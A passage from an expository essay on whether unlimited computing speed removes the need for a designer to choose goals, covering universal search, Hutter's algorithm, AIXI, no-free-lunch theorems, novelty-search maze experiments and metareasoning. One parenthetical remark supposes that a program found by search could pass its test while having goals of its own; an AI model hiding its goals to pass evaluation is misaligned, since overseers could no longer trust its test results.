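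Unlimited speed would still help, since people have surely not learned everything they can from the data they already have. A fast computer could also work out which measurement would be most informative, but somebody would have to take that measurement.

A project can therefore lack any of four things. It lacks speed if a known procedure would produce the answer but takes too long. It lacks data if the answer depends on facts that nobody has collected. It lacks a verifier if nobody can tell whether a given answer is right, and it lacks a goal if nobody has decided what would make one answer better than another. The laptop supplies only speed. According to johnswentworth, data scientists know this from experience. Clients rarely arrive with both the necessary data and a problem that requires only good prediction, and the hard part is turning what they want into a prediction problem.

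### Searching through every program

If speed is all a project lacks, its designer doesn't need to know a method for solving the problem, because the computer can search for one. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains how, starting with a choice between two algorithms. Suppose one would take 10 seconds and the other an hour, but the designer doesn't know which is which. Running both at half speed gives the answer in 20 seconds, twice what the faster one would take alone.

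*Universal search*, which the mathematician Leonid Levin discovered, does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal shares of the time, and a program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of it. If the programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares would be a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, which add up to one. The shares never add up to more than one as long as no program is the beginning of another. Most programs print nonsense or never finish, so the search checks each output and continues until one passes.

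If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *T* steps, including checking, universal search takes at most about 2ˡ × *T* steps. The multiplier is 1,048,576 for a 20-bit program and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. On a machine that performs a trillion steps a second, universal search would find a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps within about a millisecond. Finding a 100-bit program with the same running time could take 40 trillion years. Entering a 32-digit number in the laptop's speed field would cut this to less than a minute.

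A hundred bits is only enough for about 12 characters of text, and most useful programs are much longer. Each extra digit in the speed field allows for programs about 3.3 bits longer, so finding a program of 1,000 characters takes a speed with about 2,400 digits, or most of a printed page. One commenter proposed searching all programs shorter than 100 megabytes. That would take a number about 240 million digits long, and someone typing one digit a second would need more than seven years to enter it. (The story does let the owner feed in data from the internet.)

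Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, defined the problems to which the method applies. Given an input *x*, the task is to find a *y* of similar length that has a certain property, which a computer can check quickly. Finding a proof of limited length is one of his examples. He stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a small additional term. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) remarks that he gave no indication of how to construct it. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov thought the algorithm too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov agreed to support the paper, which Levin submitted in 1972, only if it also included the result that several well-known search problems are as hard as any. The paper became famous for that second result.

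A cleverer schedule can't remove the enormous multiplier. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, observed that the multiplier must grow faster than any fixed power of the program's length unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has disproved it.

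### The fastest algorithm for a well-defined problem

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) replaced the enormous multiplier with a factor of 5. The designer provides a formal specification of the problem, which can be a correct but very slow program. Hutter's algorithm then divides its time among three tasks.

- It spends 10% of the time going through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the specification, and does so within a stated time.
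- It spends another 10% calculating what those stated times come to for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest time limit, first for one step, then two, then four and so on. When a run finishes, the algorithm prints the result and stops.

Hutter proved that his algorithm takes at most 5*t* + *ds* + *c* steps on a given input. Here *t* is the proven time limit on that input for any program that provably solves the problem, *s* is the time needed to calculate that limit, and *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the input. He illustrates this with the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a known method takes some multiple of *n*^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method taking a multiple of *n*² log *n* existed. If one exists, along with the necessary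 proofs, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of 5 of it on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the method.

On ordinary computers, *c* is a problem because it doubles with every extra bit in the proof. Hutter's formula for *c* is 40 × 2^(length + 1), multiplied by a factor that grows like the square of the length. For a 1,000-bit proof, about 125 characters long, *c* is around 10³⁰⁹ steps. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous", and adds that the program needs to do this work only once if it will solve the same problem for many inputs.

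No finite constant matters on a laptop with unlimited speed, so the conditions of Hutter's theorem matter more here. The theorem requires a formal specification, a proof that the faster program matches it, and a time limit that is provable and quick to calculate. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) treats provable correctness and a provable time limit as part of what Hutter means by "well-defined". Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems, the theorem "does not help at all."

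The laptop's owner would hardly need the theorem, because they could run the slow specification at a high enough speed. The choice of method, which made so much difference in the SAT experiments, stops mattering at unlimited speed, provided that someone has specified what counts as a solution.

### A proof and a cure

Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of some statement and will accept one of up to 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters. There are about 4 × 10³⁰¹⁰ strings to try. If checking each takes about 100 million steps, which is the square of its length, the job takes 4 × 10³⁰¹⁸ steps. A 3,018-digit number in the speed field is enough to finish it in a minute. The mathematician then has either a proof or the certain knowledge that there is no proof that short. (There might still be a longer one.)

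Computers with limited speed benefit from the same verifier. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI, many of them formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A reader can trust a checked proof without knowing how the AI found it. But the check doesn't establish whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, or whether it is important.

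With the laptop, the mathematician wouldn't even have to pick a statement, because a short program could print every theorem that has a proof of up to 10,000 bits. This is a problem for the designer-limit argument, which relies largely on computing time being scarce. On an ordinary computer, working on a dull question uses up time that could have gone to a better one. On the laptop, dull questions take no extra time, so the designer can ask them all. But the output would begin with theorems like 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of it. The mathematician would still have to choose what to read, or write a program that picks out the interesting theorems, which requires a definition of "interesting".

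D3 also needs a small qualification. The proof of a dull theorem might contain a technique that solves an important problem. The proof would then be worth more than the question it answered, but a person or a program would have to notice that the technique applied to the other problem.

Finding a cure for ageing is very different, partly because "cure" isn't a precise goal. Suppose one treatment adds 20 years of life in poor health and another adds five years in good health. People disagree about which is better, so the designer has to choose before a computer can rank them. The designer might also have to decide how many deaths from side effects would be acceptable, and whether a very expensive treatment counts.

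Even if people settled all this, the project would still lack data and a verifier. The verifier could be a trial on real people, but it might take decades to show whether a treatment adds 20 years, because the laptop doesn't speed up aging. It could also be a simulated body, but that would raise Yitz's difficulty with the cell again on a much larger scale.

Even a very good simulation does not solve the problem if it is imperfect. Suppose there are a trillion possible drugs and exactly one works. The simulation always recognizes a real cure, but it also wrongly approves one useless drug in a million. The laptop would test all trillion and return about a million and one apparent cures. Picking one of these at random gives about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the real cure. That is a million times better than picking from the original trillion, but more speed won't improve it. Doctors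 would have to test the remaining drugs, or biologists would have to make the simulation more accurate.

Genewein and colleagues also warn that AI could go far beyond human ability without being omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing. It could still be enormously useful to medicine. The proof and the cure both seem like excellent things to ask for, but the proof needs only the laptop, while the cure may need many years of laboratory work.

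### What no finite speed can do

Some clear questions remain out of reach. The best-known is the *halting problem*, which is to find a general method of determining whether a program will eventually stop. If the owner runs a program on the laptop and it stops, the question is settled for that program, but one that is still running after a minute might stop on the next step.

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong about D in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

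The owner could type in a speed high enough to finish every halting program up to some fixed length. There are only finitely many such programs, so one of them must take the longest, and any speed that is enough for that one will do. But there is no general method for calculating such a speed, because that method would solve the halting problem.

One commenter proposed a way to get infinitely many steps out of the laptop. A program would tell the laptop to run a copy of the program at twice the speed, the copy would do the same, and so on. If the first stage took a second, the next would take half a second and the one after that a quarter, so all the stages together would take two seconds. Yitz replied that the laptop only runs what an ordinary computer could run in principle, and that programs running on it have no way to call it.

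Another commenter raised the *continuum hypothesis*, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all decimals. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it, so no amount of searching will find a proof from them. Mathematicians can add the hypothesis or its negation as a new axiom, but they would need a reason to prefer one, which the existing axioms don't provide.

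The halting problem doesn't support D3, however. Knowing whether any given program will stop would be extremely useful, and the obstacle isn't a poor choice of question.

### Searching for a system that chooses the problems

A strong reply from a defender of the redirection argument is that the owner doesn't have to choose good problems, because the laptop can search for a system that is better at choosing them. One commenter on the story thought a speed of 2^(2^100) would make it possible to build a superhuman AI within a day. Yitz asked what the program's "win condition" would be.

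The commenter suggested running all programs up to some length on a set of inputs and keeping the one whose outputs come closest to those wanted. This criterion requires a set of examples, which could be human decisions about which problems to work on. The search would then find a program that predicts those decisions, and people could let it make similar ones. The program might be very useful, but the standard it applied for a good problem would come from the examples. Yitz had a related worry that the output of a vastly larger version of the language model GPT-3 might only resemble its training data and never contain an insight beyond human ability.

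Another possibility is to look for the most capable agent. Hutter (2003) described one, called *AIXI*, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. To choose an action, it considers every computable process that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Yudkowsky (2015) thinks that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve any ordinary problem that a human or even an intergalactic civilization could.

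Running AIXI exactly would require a solution to the halting problem, so even the laptop couldn't do it. But Hutter also described a version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps per cycle. It takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps, which is finite, so the laptop could run it.

AIXI can work out which facts to gather and which problems to solve to earn a high reward, but not what the reward should be for. Hutter explains that people will eventually be part of the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He also says that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even defining those problems properly is a challenge. The laptop story illustrates the same point.

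*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than a sum of rewards, but somebody still has to supply the goal, and not every goal is suitable. In one example, an agent can press a button once, and receives 1 − 1/*t* if it does so at step *t*. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so even unlimited speed can't find a best plan because none exists. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) avoids such cases by assuming, among other things, that rewards have an upper limit and that rewards in the distant future count for very little.

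The designer's starting assumptions also matter. AIXI favors shorter programs, but which programs are shorter depends on the language they are written in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a perverse choice of language can severely impair the agent. Such a language could give the agent a strong initial belief that it will never get reward again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. The agent would then follow the routine and never learn that the belief is false. Adding some deliberate exploration can fix this, but the designer has to choose that too.

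A designer who searches for the system that does best on average across all possible tasks still has to choose a reward. The *Legg-Hutter score* measures intelligence roughly by this average, with simpler tasks counting for more, and AIXI has the highest score by definition. But the tasks include both ordinary checkers and the give-away version. A system that is excellent at both will play whichever one we reward it for, so we can't tell from its high score which it should play. Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. That would bring the score closer to what people want, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are.

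So this search needs a criterion too, and a search without one would have no reason to prefer a brilliant program to one that prints "Hello World". All the same, the reply does real damage to D4, the premise that the designer picks the question. A criterion can be much less specific than a problem. Someone who asks for a program that chooses research topics as well as the best scientists do might get a program that chooses topics that neither that person nor any scientist had thought of. The designer would have picked a question only in the very broad sense in which "What should we study?" is a question. D3 survives better, because a bad criterion can still make all the results worthless. (A further complication is that the program might pass the test while having goals of its own.)

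Real computers are a long way from such a search. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power, and how likely it is that the result would include an AI that transforms the world. Universal search isn't a promising way to build such an AI, because a trillion-fold speed-up (about 2⁴⁰) would let it find programs only about 40 bits longer, which is five characters of text.

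### Unlimited power

Yudkowsky once put a more extreme version of the question of ends to Robin Hanson. Suppose someone gives you unlimited power, which you can use with perfect precision and no side effects. What do you do with it, so as not to take over the world? Refusing to use it doesn't avoid the question, because you would be leaving people sick and poor when you could have helped them. Leaving the decision to others is also a decision, and you would be responsible for the consequences. Yudkowsky thought taking advice was still somewhat evasive, and asked what advice Hanson would give.

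In this thought experiment, we can't excuse our choices by saying that we had to make them, or that we wanted to help but couldn't. Aiming for "more" also no longer settles what to do. When he was younger, Yudkowsky thought the best plan was to become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and realized that he could always make a mind larger, so he would have to decide how fast it ought to grow. He had never asked that question while more intelligence was something he lacked. The same problem arises with creating happy people. If a quadrillion is good, a quintillion seems better, and there is no natural place to stop.

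This repeats the button example, in which waiting is always better. But the agent there already has a goal, which is to maximize its reward for pressing the button, whereas Yudkowsky is asking what the goal should be. Unlike the laptop, his experiment also supplies data and the ability to act, in addition to speed.

Computing can still help people choose ends. A person might want a quintillion people until a simulation showed what their lives would be like. Some disagreements about ends come from different expectations about what will happen, but others don't. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that any single utopia would make enemies of those who wanted a different one. Another answered that someone with unlimited power could redesign people's minds so that everyone was happy and nobody complained. Several others found this repugnant, though they could all have agreed on exactly what the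 redesign would do.

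## How the stated goal steers a search

Someone has to choose a goal before a search can start. The goal determines when an answer is good enough to stop at. On a computer of ordinary speed, it also affects the search itself, because most search methods use the goal to rank the candidates that aren't good enough and then use this ranking to decide where to look next. (Universal search uses a goal only to check answers, which is one reason it takes so long.) Two goals that accept exactly the same answers can therefore lead the same program to very different candidates.

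### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that no single search method is best for every goal if all possible problems count equally. Under that assumption, designers cannot use one best method for everything and compete only on speed.

They assume a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each candidate a score, so with 10 candidates and 2 scores there are 2¹⁰ possible problems. A search method tests one candidate at a time, never repeats a test, and can use all the scores so far to pick the next candidate. The theorem says that for any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of tests *m*, and any sequence of scores *s*,

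Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *b*).

Both sums run over every possible problem *f*, and P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that method *a* gets the scores *s* in its first *m* tests on that problem. Any measure of success based only on the scores therefore has the same average for both methods. The theorem compares methods after the same number of tests, regardless of how long those tests take.

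Suppose we want to find a 1 among four boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Opening two boxes reveals a 1 in 12 of the 16 cases, however we choose them. Whatever we find, each unopened box contains a 1 in exactly half of the remaining cases, so we learn nothing about where to look next. Opening three boxes reveals a 1 in 14 cases. A faster machine can open more boxes in the same time, but this helps every method equally on average, including picking boxes at random.

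Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all problems, a method that always moves towards better scores does no better than one that always moves towards worse ones.

This happens because most possible problems look like random noise, where a near miss doesn't help find the solution. Real problems usually have some structure, and even a little can make one method better than another. Suppose three plots of land lie in a row, with heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres in some order, and we want to find the highest. One method measures the middle plot, then the left, then the right. The other measures the left, then the right, then the middle.

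| Heights, left to right | Dip in the middle? | Measurements needed, middle first | Measurements needed, ends first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | No | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

Averaged over all six arrangements, the two methods take the same number of measurements. If the land never dips in the middle, starting there takes 1.75 measurements on average, and starting at the ends takes 2.25. If it always dips in the middle, starting at the ends takes 1.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for starting in the middle.

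Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods have the same average performance if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a problem in the set. The six arrangements meet this condition. The four without a dip do not, because swapping the last two heights in 2, 3, 1 produces a dip. They also show that a set fails this condition if there is any real limit on how sharply the score can change between neighbouring candidates, or on how many separate low points it can have. Many practical problems have such limits. For example, the temperature in one street is close to the temperature in the next, so each reading in a search for the warmest place in a city also indicates the temperature nearby.

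They also show that sets meeting the condition are rare. With the four boxes, their formula gives 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) rightly gives little weight to a similar argument from rarity, since the problems people face are not drawn at random from all possible problems. The argument from limits on steepness is better, because we can check whether a given kind of problem has such limits.

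Structure helps only if the method suits it. Someone who knows that the land has a regular shape, but not whether it dips, has no reason to prefer either order of measurement. Wolpert and Macready make the general point that a method's performance depends on how well "aligned" it is with the problems it is applied to. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well aligned with it.

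One way to find a suitable method is to test several and keep the best. Wolpert shows that even this depends on an assumption, because averaged over all possible problems, keeping the method that did *worst* in the tests works equally well. But he adds that nobody disputes the assumption, and that it is hard to imagine a scientist preferring to keep the worst. A machine can rely on this assumption as well as a scientist can. The theorem shows that something has to match the method to the problem, but it doesn't settle whether that must be a person.

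### A maze in which getting closer doesn't help

The theorem compares different methods on the same problems. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) kept the same method and changed what it rewarded.

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the rough direction of the exit. The network used these signals to control how the robot turned and moved, and the robot had a fixed time to reach the exit. The evolutionary program, called NEAT, started with simple networks and kept a population of 250. It bred new networks from those with the highest scores, making random changes and gradually adding parts. A run succeeded when a robot finished within five units of the exit. Lehman and Stanley allowed up to 250,000 evaluations, each testing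 one network.

In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In another, it scored higher for *novelty*, which meant finishing far from where other robots had finished. The program calculated novelty from the robot's distance to its nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been novel when they appeared. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran a version that assigned scores at random. All other settings were the same.

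| Maze | Runs solved, rewarding nearness | Runs solved, rewarding novelty | Runs solved, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

Rewarding nearness always solved the medium maze, but it took 56,334 evaluations on average, against 18,274 for novelty. On the hard maze, it did no better than assigning scores at random, with 3 successes (a later passage in the paper gives 4). Rewarding novelty solved the hard maze in all but one run, and the successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average.

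Scoring robots by nearness to the exit misdirected the search because the maze has dead ends that stop close to the exit, while the real route first leads away from it. Suppose a dead end stops 20 units from the exit, and the real route passes through a point 60 units away. If a robot's score is 300 minus its final distance from the exit, a robot stuck in the dead end gets 280 and one that reaches that point on the real route gets 240, so the program breeds from the stuck robot. Its descendants can improve slightly by pressing into the corner nearest the exit, but to do any better they would have to leave the dead end and score lower for a while.

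Under the novelty score, only the first few robots to finish in the dead end score well. Once the archive contains several robots from there, robots that finish elsewhere score higher, and eventually one of them finishes at the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's plots of typical runs, the final positions of robots bred for nearness clustered around the dead ends, while those of robots bred for novelty were spread much more evenly over the maze.

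A faster computer would have helped the version that rewarded nearness very little. Lehman and Stanley graphed only the first 75,000 of 250,000 evaluations because the results stayed much the same after that. Even with all 250,000, that version solved the hard maze in only three runs.

Novelty search ignores the exit until a robot gets there, but it still ranks candidates by how different they are, so somebody has to define "different". Lehman and Stanley, who say the method ignores the objective, defined difference by the robot's final position, which is a sensible choice in a maze. When they defined it by the robot's distance from the exit, so that robots on opposite sides of the exit could count as identical, the program solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The definition didn't have to be very precise, though. Recording the robot's position 200 times during its journey instead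 of once at the end did not significantly change the results. A version that could distinguish only 16 areas of the maze still solved it, but took about three times as many evaluations.

Novelty is much less useful when there are too many ways to be different. With two outer walls missing, a robot could wander off into endless empty space, where every new spot was novel but gave no information about the maze. The novelty version then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 in 100 for nearness. Lehman and Stanley expected similar trouble in pattern classification, where nothing like a wall or gravity restricts what a program can do. Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment and found that novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while a combination of novelty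 and nearness produced more exact ones.

They got a milder result with a simulated two-legged robot. In 50 runs of each version, networks bred for distance walked an average of 2.88 metres in 15 seconds, with a best of 6.8 metres, while those bred for novelty averaged 4.04 metres, with a best of 13.7 metres. A reward for distance can eliminate the beginnings of a proper walk, because a robot that lunges forward and falls may travel further than one that starts to swing its legs rhythmically but falls sooner.

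*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalizes from results like these, arguing that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score based on it helps guide the search. That is plausible, but Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be misleading, and Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him using a count of pieces, which is also only a rough guide to winning. The experiments show that a designer can know exactly what would count as success, and have a machine fast enough to find it, yet still fail because of how the score rates unsuccessful attempts. Under premise D4, the designer picks the question, but in the maze that was easier than choosing a useful score.

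### Who does the matching?

Some people conclude from examples of this kind that the programmer supplies all the intelligence. The 2021 Mind Matters article *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* describes two hypothetical computers trying to solve *x* + 2 = 5. Computer A is the fastest supercomputer in the world, but its program tries only negative numbers. Computer B is a pocket calculator that starts at 0 and counts upwards. B finds the answer, 3, on its fourth try, and A never finds it. If B ran A's program, it would try the same wrong numbers more slowly.

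The article says that speed helps only when a computer's starting state is "well-matched" with the desired end state, and that the match comes from the programmer's skill and knowledge. It concludes that only humans can put intelligence into computers.

Mind Matters has a settled position on this subject. The site belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, part of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design. Its other articles include *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable* (2021) and *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021), which answers "No." This doesn't make the argument about the two computers wrong, and the part about matching agrees with what Wolpert and Macready proved.

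But a programmer can get a good match without knowing much. If she doesn't know whether *x* is positive or negative, she can have the computer try 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. It will find 3 on the sixth try instead of the fourth, and the same program solves *x* + 2 = −5, which B's program never would. The search takes at most about twice as many tries as it would if she knew the sign, and a computer that is twice as fast makes up for that. She still has to supply the equation, because without it the computer couldn't check that 3 was the answer.

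The article also claims that speed brings no progress towards humanlike intelligence, because general solutions to many important tasks would require solving the halting problem. Its examples include recognizing images, driving and playing any given game better than a human. This argument is much weaker, because a computer doesn't need to solve the halting problem to do such tasks well. The laptop with no speed limit could play Go perfectly, and a computer could drive as well as a person without handling every conceivable situation, since no person can do that either.

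### More computation and a clear score

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the main lesson of 70 years of research is that general methods using a lot of computation win in the end, "by a large margin." He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about the subject. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake these programs.

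Suppose built-in knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, a general method without this knowledge will catch up in less than seven years. The specialized program can stay ahead only if it also benefits from faster machines, and some programs, such as the old SAT solver Grasp, hardly do.

Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only the methods by which a program can discover things like space and objects, rather than their own ideas about them. Search and learning would then do most of the matching that the Mind Matters article reserves for the programmer. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because a learning method can work on many real problems and still be useless for most random-looking ones.

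Sutton's position in this disagreement is stronger where his evidence applies. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision among his cases. Chess and Go have rules that determine who won, and researchers can score a speech recognizer against human transcripts and an image recognizer against human labels. In each case, people had already decided what counted as right, and a computer could easily apply that standard millions of times. Methods that used more computation beat those that relied on built-in knowledge of how to reach the goal, such as how experts choose a chess move, but they still needed the rule for who wins.

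In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) accepts that Sutton's formula keeps succeeding, but asks which problems it suits and which it doesn't. He suggests that finding this boundary and designing tools for the problems beyond it might produce a different bitter lesson.

A clear score seems to be an important part of the answer, and at least one prominent AI researcher thinks the main task now is to supply one. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025), then at OpenAI, wrote that AI had reached "halftime". In the first half, researchers competed to invent better methods and models. Then reinforcement learning began to generalize, and a single recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing, difficult mathematics and using a computer by mouse and keyboard. In the second half, he argued, the emphasis would shift from solving problems to defining them, and evaluation would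 matter more than training.

Yao tried to explain why AI could beat champions and pass difficult exams without having had much effect on the economy. He thought tests differ from real work in basic ways. In a typical test, the AI completes each task alone, whereas people at work consult one another as they go. A test also treats its tasks as independent and averages the results, although real tasks come one after another and a worker can learn from each.

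Such details can determine which system looks better. Suppose system A completes 60% of tasks, no matter how many it has already done. System B completes 40% at first but learns from experience, and its success rate climbs steadily to 90% over a long project. If a test wipes each system's memory between tasks, A scores 60% and B scores 40%. If the test runs the whole project instead, B averages 65% and A still scores 60%. A company that uses the first test to choose which system to develop further will drop B, even though B would be more useful on the project, much as the maze program dropped robots that had found the right route.

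Yao's essay is one researcher's forecast and doesn't prove that defining problems is harder than solving them. It also leaves room for machines to define some of the problems, and researchers have already built systems that generate their own tasks. But the essay fits well with Sutton's examples. If a general method can reach almost any goal that a computer can score, the goals that nobody knows how to score will hold up progress more than they used to.

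Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes attempts to evaluate AI on work of that kind. One of Epoch's staff tried to get AI to do his job, including analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about it. A person can judge such an article, but not at the speed of a computer. If a search needed as many evaluations as Lehman and Stanley allowed for each maze run, an editor who read ten articles a day would take 68 years to score them all, even with a faster computer. The designer could train a program to predict the editor's verdicts and use it to guide the search. But the search would then favour whatever the program rated highly, and a highly rated article might still be far from publishable, like a robot stuck in a dead end of the maze.

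## How a system can choose its own computations

According to premise R2 of the redirection argument, a machine can work out which computations serve its goal. For example, an editor who reads ten articles a day would waste less time if the program writing them could tell which ones needed human judgment. Samuel's checkers program did a little of this when it followed some branches further than others, though Samuel had written the conditions. We can test R2 separately from the rest of the argument by assuming that the designer has set the goal and the machine only has to decide what to compute next and when to stop. Researchers call making these decisions *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning.

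One approach is to treat the choice of computation as a decision like any other. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson pointed out in 1968 that we can choose computations by how much we expect each to improve a decision, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. Good later distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I means choosing the action with the highest expected value, ignoring the effort of finding it. Type II, as he defined it in a 1971 paper, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory and used it to control search in the board game Othello.

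### What a computation is worth

The *value of computation* is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost of the computation. Summarizing Russell and Wefald's book in *Rational Metareasoning*, Liu (1999) notes that a computation can therefore be pointless either because it costs more than it gains or because it cannot make any difference.

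Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so a machine that has to act now should choose A and get 10. If it first finds out what B is worth, it will choose B half the time and get 16, and choose A the other half and get 10. The average is 13, so finding out adds 3, minus whatever the machine loses by computing before it acts.

| What B may be worth | Cost of finding out | Expected result before the cost | Value of computation |
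|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 4 | 13 | −1 |
| 0 or 16 | 0.4 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 7 or 9 | 4 | 10 | −4 |
| 7 or 9 | 0.4 | 10 | −0.4 |

If finding out B's value reduces the payoff by 4, the machine should choose A without finding out. On a machine ten times faster, the reduction is only 0.4, so finding out is worthwhile. The two machines then choose differently half the time, which is another way premise D2 can fail. But if B is worth 7 or 9, A is better in either case, so finding out B's value is a waste of time at any speed. The last two rows are a small example of the designer-limit argument, except that here the machine can work out for itself that the computation is useless and skip it.

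Hay and colleagues prove a general limit on how much computation can be worthwhile. The most that computation could add is the *value of perfect information*, which is the expected result if the machine knew everything relevant, minus the expected result of acting now. This value is 3 in the first two rows. If each computation costs *c*, a machine that chooses optimally will perform no more than 3/*c* computations on average, because otherwise it would do better to act at once. The limit is 0.75 computations at a cost of 4, and 7.5 at a cost of 0.4. A tenfold gain in speed raises the limit tenfold, unless the value of perfect information is zero, in which case the limit stays at zero.

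Speed and good selection can strengthen each other. Suppose there are now ten alternatives to A. One is worth 0 or 16, and the other nine are worth 7 or 9. Only the one worth 0 or 16 is useful to compute. A machine that can identify it in advance needs one computation, while a machine that has to try the alternatives in random order needs 5.5 on average to find it.

| Cost per computation | Expected result, useful one first | Expected result, random order |
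|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 (acts at once) | 10 (acts at once) |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.004 | 12.996 | 12.978 |

On the slow machine, good selection adds nothing, because even the useful computation would reduce the payoff by more than it adds. The machine that is ten times faster gains 0.8 without good selection and 2.6 with it. At a thousand times the original speed, selection hardly matters, because there are only ten candidates and the machine can try them all with little loss. With a million candidates, a random search would reduce the payoff by about 2,000 even at that speed, so the machine would act at once and get 10, while one that could pick out the useful computation would still get 12.996.

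Most interesting searches have far more than a million candidates. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while one common estimate for Kasparov is three. Yet he lost by only 3½ games to 2½. He made up some of the gap by judging positions better, but he must also have been extremely good at ignoring moves that weren't worth considering.

The formula requires the disadvantage of computing longer to be measured in the same units as the result, so somebody has to decide how to convert one into the other. A chess clock helps, because time spent on this move is unavailable for later ones. For a medical program, the designer may have to decide how much a minute's delay matters compared with a slightly better diagnosis. That decision is part of setting the goal, even if the designer thinks of it as a technical detail.

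### Why a fixed list won't do

A designer cannot always rely on ranking the possible computations in advance and having the machine work down the list, as an example from Hay and colleagues shows. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option 3 has a known value. The machine can find out the exact value of option 1 or option 2, but each computation lowers its payoff by 0.2.

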